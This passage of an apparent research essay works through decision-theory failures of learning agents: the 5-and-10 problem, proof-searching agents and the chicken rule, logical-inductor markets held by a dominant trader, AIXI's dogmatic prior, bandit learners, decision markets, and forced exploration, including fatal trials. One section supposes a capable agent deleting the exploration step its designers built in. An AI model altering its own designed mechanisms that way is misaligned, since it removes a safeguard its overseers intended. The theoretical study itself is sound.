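Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program. The rule also assumes a prover that draws every consequence of what it has proved. Garrabrant pointed out, in the same discussion with Gurkenglas, that a prover that doesn't do this might prove "I take the 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the 5". The longer sentence could then complete the Löbian argument without triggering the rule. In a problem known as Troll Bridge, the rule leads an agent to refuse a safe action.

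### Is the approximation to blame?

Garrabrant regards spurious proofs and the dominant trader as the same problem in two settings. He sees the chicken rule as the fix for the first and epsilon-exploration as the fix for the second. Slepnev objects that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule. He bases this on the agent in his earlier post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which he describes in modal logic, a logic with a symbol for provability.

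This agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", then takes the action with the best listed outcome. In the 5-and-10 problem it finds "if A = 10, then U = 10". It may also find "if A = 10, then U = 0", but this does no harm because the other sentence lists a better outcome. The agent would take the 5 only if it found a proof that taking the 5 also yields 10. Since taking the 5 provably yields 5, such a proof would imply that the agent does not take the 5. If the agent then took it, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false, so the agent takes the 10.

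A commenter on that post observed that the procedure contains an implicit chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it can also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, so it has reason to take that action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that works the same way. It starts with the best possible outcome and takes the first option for which it finds a proof that the option leads to that outcome. It moves to the next-best outcome only if it finds no such proof for any option.

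The oracle alone therefore doesn't protect these agents. Benson-Tilsen's agent also has one, but still takes the 5 if it tries the wrong payoff first. He proves that trying the best possible payoff first for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. An agent can leave out the explicit rule only if impossible actions look good to it.

The protection also disappears when the agent evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Med", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be 3. A procedure that checks Med before High would recommend Med. When an agent evaluates itself, its own action would refute such a proof, but this program outputs "Low" whatever the procedure recommends.

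Still, Slepnev's diagnosis fits the market surprisingly well. A logical inductor's convention for conditions priced at zero also makes impossible actions look good, so the dominant trader has to keep the price of "the agent takes the 10" slightly above zero. In a complete search for proofs, either Peano arithmetic refutes the action and every payoff is provable, or it does not and only the true payoff is provable. Only the approximation can nearly rule out an action while leaving its estimated payoff unconstrained.

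The failure is still hard to avoid. An agent that must act before its computations finish always works with an approximation, and it often can't prove in time what each action yields. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that uses expected utilities instead of proofs has to condition on actions it will not take, which may have probability zero. A commenter on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* argued for the same reason that EDT still needs something like the chicken rule.

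### A prior that forbids experiments

If limited computing power were the whole cause, an agent with unlimited computing power would avoid this failure. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has no computing limits, so it is uncertain about which environment it is in but not about logic. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes more, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

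Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy forever. Take any computable policy π, such as "always take the 5". Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. As soon as the agent departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero forever. For a small number ε, they define the new mixture

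ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

and call it the dogmatic prior. It still gives every computable environment some positive probability, so it rules nothing out.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards. Any departure from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value greater than ε from doing so.

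If ε is 0.01, the prior odds of ν against ξ are 100 to 1, and a departure is worth at most 1/101. A dominant trader with $100 against a rival's $1 can likewise hold the price of the 10 at 1/101. Prior weight plays the same role as wealth. In both cases, the side that is wrong about the untried action loses none of its weight or money, because nothing that happens distinguishes the two sides.

Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine arm that pays something on average, even if another arm pays more. In a task where AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. AIXI still learns to perfectly predict the value of the policy it follows, and fails to learn only the value of actions it does not take.

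An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids the failure in the prediction task, because a threat of lasting punishment cannot deter it. Bayesian agents also succeed in certain environments where no mistake is permanent because every situation stays reachable, if they look further and further ahead. AIXI itself stops obeying once it expects less than ε from doing so, since it then has little to lose.

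Leike and Hutter call such a prior unnatural, but they find no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Each prior corresponds to a choice of programming language, and environments with shorter programs in that language get more weight. One possible test of naturalness is whether the dogmatic language can run programs from an ordinary language with only a few extra bits. For an ε of 0.01, 7 extra bits are enough, so this test barely excludes the dogmatic prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version of the proof that pairs every environment with a twin that is identical while the agent follows π but punishes any departure from it, and gives the twin far more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still counts the dogmatic prior as a notable obstacle for AIXI and suggests adding exploration to remedy it.

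### Learners that stop too early

The dogmatic prior is extremely pessimistic, but a learner with a reasonable prior can also end up on the worse option. Economists and statisticians know this from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses which of a slot machine's several arms to pull without knowing their payouts.

The simplest learner always pulls the arm with the highest average payoff so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) includes the classic example, in which the learner starts by pulling each of two arms once. If the better arm pays 0 and the worse arm pays 1, the learner stays with the worse arm forever, because that arm's average stays above zero while the better arm's average stays at zero without further pulls. If the better arm pays 80% of the time and the worse one 50%, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. According to later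 work that the paper reviews, such failures remain substantially likely even if the learner begins with many pulls of each arm, and a positive chance of failure is typical of bandits with finitely many arms.

That learner never values information. But in 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that even an optimal learner, which weighs what it would learn from each pull, can settle on the worse arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes Brezzi and Lai's later generalisation of his result and adds that the result depends on discounting, or valuing later rewards less than earlier ones. An optimal learner that does not discount eventually finds the better arm.

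Suppose one arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is either 80% or 20%, with both equally likely at the start. Each round counts 90% as much as the one before. The optimal learner begins with the uncertain arm. Every success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four, and every failure divides them by four. Calculating the value of continuing shows that the learner should switch to the fixed arm once failures outnumber successes by two.

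If the arm is the good one, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. The learner then switches to the arm that always pays 0.5 and learns nothing new, so it never switches back. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes the same point about any rule that depends only on the learner's current beliefs. Once the learner chooses an arm with a known, fixed payout, its beliefs stop changing, so it keeps choosing that arm.

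The optimal learner reasons correctly. When it gives up on an arm, it assigns a probability of 1/17 to the arm being good, and 1 in 17 learners in its position has in fact abandoned a good arm. It stops because it is impatient and expects to lose more than it gains by continuing. The dominant trader and the dogmatic prior keep the agent on the worse option without weighing those losses and gains, and their low estimates for the alternative do not come from experience.

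All these agents end up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. A driver who believes patrols fine everyone who exceeds 50 will keep to 50 and never discover that the road has no patrols. An agent that takes the 5 every day because it thinks the 10 is worth 0.01 is in a self-confirming equilibrium with a single player.

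### Markets that guide a decision

People have proposed making real decisions with conditional contracts like the ones in a logical inductor. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option on the condition that the decision-maker chooses it. The decision-maker then takes the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. Futarchy would choose a government's policies this way. Decision markets follow the same naive rule, but with human traders, who may learn that they can profit by misleading the decision-maker.

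Suppose a company will fund one of two projects. Market prices currently imply a 20% chance of success for project A and 70% for project B, but a trader knows that the true chances are 60% and 80%. The company pays each trader $100 times the reduction they make in the forecast's squared error. A trader who moves a forecast to the true probability therefore earns, on average, $100 times the square of the correction.

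An honest trader moves A to 60% and B to 80%. The company chooses B and cancels the bets on A, and the trader expects to earn 100 × 0.1², or $1. A dishonest trader moves A to 60% but pushes B down to 50%. The company chooses A, and the trader expects to earn 100 × 0.4², or $16. The false forecast for B costs the trader nothing, because the company cancels the bets on B. Even with no stake in either project, the trader does better if the company chooses A, because the forecast for A needs the larger correction and the trader gets paid for correcting it only if A is chosen.

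Yiling Chen and co-authors proved that a decision market can give traders strict incentives to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. When every option does, the market can create those incentives by scaling payments. If the chosen option had probability p of being chosen, bets on it pay 1/p times the usual amount, which on average offsets the chance that they would have been refunded.

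In the example, suppose the company chooses the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Honest forecasts now earn $16 for A and $1 for B on average, or $17 in total. The dishonest trader still earns $16 for A but loses 100 × (0.3² − 0.1²), or $8, for making the forecast for B worse, so the total is $8. The probabilities of choosing A and B don't affect either total. However, the company must sometimes fund the project it thinks is worse, and when it does, every payment is 20 times as large.

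Even without dishonest traders, people have little reason to correct the forecast for an unpopular option. If a contract is priced 10 cents too low but its option has only a 2% chance of being chosen, buying it earns 0.2 cents on average and ties up the buyer's money until the decision. The price can therefore stay wrong even if everyone in the market knows it is wrong.

Conditional prices can also mislead when they are accurate. Suppose a city builds flood walls only where its engineers privately expect severe floods. Traders who notice this will correctly forecast more damage in places with walls than in places without them. These prices partly reflect where the city chooses to build, so a council that reads them as the effect of building would reject walls that work. Settling the bets does not correct this mistake, because the forecasts are right. If the prices alone determined where to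 build, the engineers' private knowledge could no longer influence the choice, but the council would also lose that knowledge unless the engineers traded on it or published it first.

### What one trial would change

The failure can occur without a rich trader. In each case, the agent's low estimate of an action's value keeps it from taking that action, so it doesn't get the evidence that could correct the estimate. But the reason the estimate stays low differs between cases, so trying the action once would have different effects.

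| Source of the beliefs | What keeps the estimate low | What one trial would do |
|---|---|---|
| Market with a dominant trader | Bets on the action are refunded | Ruin a trader who staked everything, but hardly hurt a cautious one |
| Proof search | A theorem that the action yields nothing | No trial can happen, since the theorem is true only because the agent does not take the action |
| Dogmatic prior | A punishing environment that predicts the same as its rivals until the agent departs from the policy | Any reward above zero would refute that environment |
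| Optimal bandit learner | An unlucky run of results | In the example above, one success would bring the learner back to the arm |
| Decision market | Refunds, and traders who profit from a low forecast | Make traders pay for false forecasts about the chosen option |

No experience can contradict the proof-searching agent's theorem about the 10, because if the agent took the 10, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. That agent needs a different way of reasoning, which the chicken rule provides. The other agents' estimates persist because the agents avoid the experience that could contradict them, so it may be enough to make those agents try every action from time to time.

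## Forcing every action to be tried: how often and at what cost

The simplest way to make an agent try every action is to have it set its estimates aside now and then. Garrabrant does this by putting two steps in front of the naive rule. With ε (epsilon) a small number such as 1%, the agent works down this list and stops at the first step that applies:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the 10.
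3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

The agent therefore takes an action whenever the market prices imply that it almost certainly won't. The first two steps rarely both apply, because the two prices add up to about a dollar. Agents that search for proofs use the chicken rule for the same purpose, but they never have to act on it, whereas this agent sometimes takes the unpromising action.

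### Trials that nobody can foresee

The program's trials are unpredictable even though it uses no randomness. Suppose a dominant trader keeps the estimate for the 10 at 0.01, so that step 3 always favours the 5. The agent then takes the 10 exactly when the price of "A_n = 10" is below 1 cent. This makes the sentence similar to χ from the first section, which is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders again profit by buying below the threshold and selling above it.

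Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence converges to the threshold, here 1 cent. They compare the market to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, the person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The more confident the person becomes in the claim, the more reason they have to doubt it, and vice versa, so their belief ends up very close to 80%. The market's price similarly ends up so close to 1 cent that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. To any efficient test, the price appears to have a 1% chance of falling below 1 cent, and on days when it does, the agent takes the 10.

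The trial days must be unpredictable to the traders. If the agent took the 10 on every hundredth day, the dominant trader could bet accurately on those days and hold the estimate down on the other 99 without ever losing money. If the trials are unpredictable, the trader is still holding its false bets when one comes. The trader that staked everything loses it all at the first trial, and the cautious one loses control of the price at the sixth, which at a rate of 1% would come around day 600.

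In the 5-and-10 problem, the estimate recovers even without those losses. The price of "A_n = 10" can't stay below 1 cent by any fixed margin, because the agent would then be certain to take the 10 and traders would bid the price up. The gap between that price and the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" still shrinks to zero, so the ratio of the two prices now converges to 1. William_S wanted to create such a floor with specially funded traders, but they aren't needed here because the agent takes the action whenever its price falls below 1 cent.

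Once the estimates are right, the agent normally takes the 10 and takes the 5 only as a trial. It earns 0.5 on 1% of days and 1 on the rest, an average of 0.995 a day.

Garrabrant's exact claim is a little weaker: the "lower density" of taking the 5 is at most ε. This means the share of days on which the agent has taken the 5 keeps returning to about ε or less, but may rise above that in between. Trials could arrive in long bursts, as long as no efficient trader can predict them. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such swings only when forecasts are spaced widely enough for a polynomial-time machine to work out each answer before the next forecast is due.

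*Embedded Agency* concludes that an agent that isn't forced to try every action has no guarantee of learning realistic counterfactuals, though an agent that is forced to still gets some wrong, for instance when others predict what it will do.

### How quickly trials may become rarer

At a fixed trial rate of 1%, the agent never does better than 0.995 a day, however much it has learned, so trials should become rarer over time. But a trader that starts out rich enough can survive its false bets if they lose money only a limited number of times. The expected number of trials over all time must therefore be infinite, while the share of days spent on trials should go to zero.

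Suppose for now that a random device picks the days for trying a neglected action. Three possible rates compare as follows:

| Chance of a trial on day n | Expected trials in 1,000 days | In a million days | Over all time | Long-run share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | infinite | 1% |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | infinite | 0 |
| 2^(−n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent tries the action on day n with probability 2^(−n), it has a 29% chance of never trying it and less than one chance in 600,000 of making the six trials needed to dislodge the cautious trader. If the probability is 1/n, the expected number of trials passes six on day 227 and keeps growing very slowly.

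The rate 1/n meets both conditions, but the dominant trader can still get around it by lying only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of a trial on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. The expected number of costly trials over all time is therefore 1, so a rich enough trader can make the agent choose badly on nearly all of these days. That is a serious failure if those are the days that matter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) raises a related objection to exploring with probability 1/t at time t. Such an agent may never learn about something that is visible only once every 2^t steps, and an agent whose exploration fades more slowly can miss events that are rarer still.

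Self-prediction does even worse than a random device here. If the agent replaces ε with 1/n in its first two steps, a second trader can stop it from exploring on the chosen days by holding the price of "A_n = 10" just above the threshold. If this takes one share on each of those days, the trader loses about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a dollar and so on, about a dollar in total. Against a fixed threshold of 1 cent, it would lose a cent a share every time and eventually run out of money. Garrabrant has pointed out that the same trick defeats any threshold that goes to zero at a quickly computable rate, because traders can always find days sparse enough to afford the losses.

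His solution is to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a trader could pick out. Traders must be efficient programs, so these are the sets that an efficient program can list. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. If day n is the k-th day in X, then X adds p(X)/k to the chance of a trial on day n. The expected number of trials on the days in X is then at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The total chance of a trial on day n still goes to zero as n grows, because each set's contribution shrinks to zero and the weights have a finite sum.

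For example, suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2 and the set of powers of two has weight 1/4. Day 512 is the ninth power of two, so these two sets alone give it a trial with probability 1/2 × 1/512 + 1/4 × 1/9, or 2.9%, compared with 0.2% at the plain rate of 1/n. The guarantee only concerns the long run, though. The powers of two contribute six expected trials only after about fifteen billion such days, and the dominant trader could keep the agent on the wrong action on most of them.

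### Tests as part of the definition of rationality

Infinite testing can also be part of what it means for an agent to be rational. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that chooses an option each round and estimates the reward it will get. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Their criterion has two parts:

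- The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. Over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

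Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each test can lower the record by at most 1, and only infinitely many tests can lower it without limit.

The agent stuck on the 5 estimates 0.5, so the hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1" gives a higher estimate every day. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis, the reward is exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the criterion doesn't let the agent keep rejecting it. To meet the criterion, the agent must estimate 1 on all but finitely many days. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, which means taking the 10 on nearly all days.

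A pessimistic hypothesis about the 10 doesn't affect this agent, because it only has to test hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects. The criterion also requires less exploration than a fixed ε. An agent that already gets 1 for the 10 need not test "take the 5 and expect 0.5", and where tests are necessary, the criterion doesn't set how often they must occur. But the agent must still test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for an option, even if another hypothesis predicts a bad outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the present round's reward, so they don't count the harm that a test does to later rounds.

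### When one trial is fatal

Suppose that from day 2 onwards, one of the available actions would destroy the agent. If the agent tries this action with probability 1% each day, independently, its chance of surviving to the end of day 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If the probability on day n is 1/n, that chance is 1 in 1,000, and it falls towards zero over time. At 2^(−n), the agent has a 58% chance of surviving forever, but that rate also lets a rich trader avoid ruin. This conflict is unavoidable when the trials are independent, because ruining every hostile trader requires the daily probabilities to have an infinite sum, while the agent can have a chance of never trying the fatal action only if the sum is finite.

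Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. An agent in a trap with no way out is optimal by this standard, because nothing it could do would earn more.

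Their theorem says that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either bring the event about or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that no recognisable opportunity keeps coming up in which the agent could cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability only by losing a great deal else. (They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability.)

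The theorem depends on what they call the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The proof then works as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only nine times, though the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth try and pays the maximum reward forever after it.
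3. The agent never makes the tenth try, so nothing it observes distinguishes the two environments, and it behaves the same in both.
4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up the maximum while earning clearly less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
5. The same argument works for any other number in place of nine, so the agent has to try the course of action infinitely often.

If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving k tries is at most 0.99^k, which goes to zero as k grows. The No Heaven Assumption is necessary for step 4 because an agent that already earned nearly the maximum could ignore the second environment and lose little.

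The imagined environment is the opposite of the punishing one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Exaggerated fear of punishment stops an agent from learning, but an agent that has to test every possible route to heaven eventually gets killed. It has to test them all because the guarantee must hold in every computable environment. Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have badly misled the field about dangerous environments.

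Exploring more intelligently doesn't remove the danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its exploration probability goes to zero. But Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the later theorem applies to it. Cohen and colleagues also report that Inq and two similar agents try everything even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

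An alternative agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. This is weaker than a guarantee of optimality, since the mentor may be far from optimal, and the agent is safe only to the extent that the mentor can be trusted.

### Would the agent keep its exploration step?

*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post, lists actions that nobody should try just to see what happens: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. The post predicts that a capable agent would delete its exploration step for this reason. AIXI, for example, believes that adding random trials to its policy can only lower its expected reward.

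The post argues that an agent should explore when the information will improve later decisions by more than the trial loses, and when the trial probably won't lead into a trap. An agent following the naive rule can't take this into account, because each day has its own utility. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that taking the 10 always yields 1 and a 99% chance that it always yields nothing. Trying it loses 0.49 today on average. If the trial succeeds, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later day, so the expected gain is 0.005 per later day. The trial is worthwhile if more than 98 days remain after today. But under the naive rule the agent compares only today's 0.5 with today's 0.01, so it rejects the trial however many days remain.

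An agent that adds up its rewards over time can also decide when to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing before some unknown day and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this day never comes. Each day's reward counts 90% as much as the previous day's. Trying the second action on the first day and giving up if it fails is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the second action still gives nothing on day 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent does better to stop exploring.

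This kind of agent still relies on its beliefs, so a dogmatic prior can keep it from ever running a trial. *Musings on Exploration* admits this and suggests that the agent consult a human early on, when it suspects a trap. It expects ordinary evidence to expose most false fears later in the agent's life. For example, small nuclear tests show the danger of a full arsenal without anyone having to launch one. A commenter replied that some hypotheses might predict well until a critical moment and only then mislead the agent, so it would have no earlier evidence against them.

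Other commenters defended exploration steps. One doubted that an agent would delete a step it could recognise as useful. Another noted that calculating the optimum in full usually takes far more computation than simple exploratory methods. A third argued that an agent learns mostly from the trials of similar but simpler agents, which it may be able to simulate, so only a few of those agents need to be harmed. Someone replied that the usual schedules still call for infinitely many trials, so learning from other agents wouldn't make any agent explore less.

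Recognising the use of the step seems to me the hard part for an agent that follows the naive rule. An agent stuck on the 5 expects to lose 0.49 each time it tries the 10, and an agent that has correctly settled on the 10 expects to lose 0.5 each time it tries the 5. Judged by today's utility, both have almost the same reason to delete the step, though only the first still needs it.

### Telling too little exploration from too much

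Average earnings can't reliably distinguish the two faults. Over 1,000 days, an agent that explores at a constant 1% takes the 5 about ten times and loses about 5 units of utility. Another agent takes the 10 except on days that are powers of two, when a dominant trader makes it take the 5. Over the same period, it takes the 5 nine times and loses 4.5 units.

The estimates on the bad days are more informative. When it takes the 5, the first agent correctly values the 10 at about 1, while the second values it at about zero. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can also predict the second agent's next bad day, whereas nobody could have predicted the first agent's. Sorting the settled contracts by kind of day would expose the second agent too, because none of its contracts on the 10 has ever settled on a day whose number is a power of two. A longer record of earnings only makes its mistake harder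 to see, because it has just one more bad day each time the record doubles in length, while the first agent keeps losing about 5 units every 1,000 days.

Over-exploration is harder to detect when a trial can be fatal, since the agent's record looks fine until the trial happens. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each try a fatal action with probability 1/n on day n, starting on day 2. After 1,000 days, about one copy would still be running, and its record would contain no sign that the action was dangerous.

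## Forced trials that mislead: predictors and copies of the agent

A forced trial shows only what an action is worth when it is forced, which may differ from what it is worth when the agent chooses it. Garrabrant points out that an agent with an exploration step can take the same action either because the step forces it or because the estimates favour it. The two cases can differ trivially in how long the program runs, but also in how well others can predict the action. Trials ruin a dominant trader only if no trader can foresee them, whereas traders soon learn what the agent usually chooses. This difference in predictability doesn't matter in the 5-and-10 problem, where the 10 is worth 1 whether or not anyone predicted the action, but it does matter when someone's forecast of the action affects the payoff.

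### Newcomb's problem with the agent's own prices

The standard example of such a payoff is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Robert Nozick remarked in his 1969 paper on the problem, as quoted by Scott Aaronson, that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but people divide almost evenly over which answer it is.

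Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the closed box ("one-boxing") has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both ("two-boxing") has an expected value of $11,000, which is $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. CDT treats the forecast as fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

In Garrabrant's version, the agent's own market is the predictor. The agent and its exploration step are the same as before, but its utility is now

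U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets a much larger reward if the market predicts that the agent will take the 5. Taking the 5 therefore corresponds to one-boxing. The predictor is no more powerful than the agent, since both rely on the same prices.

| Price of "the agent takes the 5" | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
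|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The 10 is worth 0.005 more in every row, while each action is worth 0.098 more at a price of 0.99 than at a price of 0.01.

Let ε be 1%, and suppose the traders at first undervalue the 10, so the agent takes the 5 except on trial days. The price of "the agent takes the 5" settles near 0.99, and the agent gets 0.104 on an ordinary day. About one day in a hundred, the exploration step makes the agent take the 10, and it gets 0.109. The trial payoff is always this high because the step applies only when the price of taking the 10 is below 1 cent, so the market is more than 99% sure of the 5. Traders who valued the 10 at less than 0.109 lose money at each trial, and the estimate for the 10 climbs past 0.104.

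The agent starts choosing the 10. For the first few days it still gets almost 0.109, because the market price still reflects its old habit. Then traders profit by betting that it will take the 10, and the price of "the agent takes the 5" falls. Once the price drops below 0.94, the agent earns less than it did before it switched. It doesn't switch back, because the 10 is still worth 0.005 more than the 5 at the new price. The price ends up near 0.01, where an ordinary day pays 0.011 and a trial of the 5 pays 0.006, so the trials seem to confirm that the agent chose well. Its average income, including trials, has fallen from about 0.104 a day to about 0.011.

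Without the exploration step, a dominant trader could have kept this agent choosing the 5 forever, and the agent would have earned about 0.105 a day. The trader that halves the agent's income in the 5-and-10 problem would increase it here.

The checks that detect a dominant trader don't detect this failure, because plenty of contracts on both actions have settled and inductors with differently distributed wealth arrive at the same estimates. Those estimates are correct for the day on which the market makes them. An observer could notice the loss by replacing the agent with a program that always outputs 5, which would earn about 0.105 a day. Sorting the settled contracts by the action's price on that day would also help, because it would show that early in the record the agent never took the 10 on a day when the market priced that action as likely.

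A predictor that can foresee the trials removes the problem. Suppose a much more powerful inductor makes the forecast and knows when the agent will explore. A trial of the 10 then pays only 0.010, while taking the 5 pays 0.105, so the agent learns to take the 5. Garrabrant relies on such a predictor to set this difficulty aside when he turns to his second obstacle, in which the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't. (His post says that the agent would settle on the 10, apparently by a slip, since the payoffs he describes favour the 5.)

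### How an agent learns to defect

The predictor can also be another player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Say each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Garrabrant considers an agent playing against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose the opponent cooperates with the same probability that the market gives to the agent cooperating.

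| Price of "the agent cooperates" | Average payoff for cooperating | Average payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.04 |

If the agent starts out cooperating, its rare trial defections nearly always meet a cooperating opponent and score 4.96 on average, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects more often. The agent treats this change as independent of its own action, because on any given day it is. Its average score falls from 2.97 to 1.04 a round.

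Against an exact copy, the agent would learn to cooperate instead. A copy running the same program on the same prices would explore on the same days, so a trial defection would meet a defection, for a payoff of 1, while cooperation would give a payoff of 3. The agent learns to defect only if its opponent can predict its habits but not its trials. This would also be the case for two copies that used separate random devices to pick their trial days.

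The naive rule is a form of EDT, which recommends one-boxing and cooperating with a good imitator because the agent's action is correlated with the forecast. Unpredictable trials have no such correlation, so an agent that learns from them oddly ends up acting as CDT recommends, even though it follows a form of EDT.

### Knowing what the predictor will say

More computing power doesn't fix the problem, and can cause it even without exploration. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a puzzle described by Gary Drescher, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent can therefore work out the predictor's forecast, which tells it what is in the closed box. Given either forecast, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The predictor knows enough about the agent to foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that couldn't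 compute the forecast might have received $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Slepnev's formal model of this. The predictor reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but looks only at proofs up to a certain length. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, which ZFC can prove sound, and has no limit on proof length. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

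1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can trace it to the end and prove what the predictor does.
2. If the predictor fills the box, Peano arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent finds no proof of $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It does find a proof that taking both yields $1,000, and again it takes both.
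4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the closed one empty.

The agent gets $1,000 when it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic and the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC. If the two swap axioms and proof-length limits, the agent gets $1,000,000. By searching ZFC proofs up to a certain length, it can prove that it takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does. The predictor now looks for such a proof in Peano arithmetic, so one-boxing provably yields $1,000,000, and no action provably yields more.

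Logical inductors simplify the comparison between the agent and the predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) explains that an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger axioms, so the two differ only in running time. The agent has the market of day n, while the predictor has only the market of an earlier day g(n). The predictor might fill the box if its price for one-boxing is at least 95 cents, or put in money in proportion to that price. If the agent settles into a habit, the predictor eventually learns it. But the agent can read the predictor's price exactly, and at any price, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

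### Trials that others can foresee

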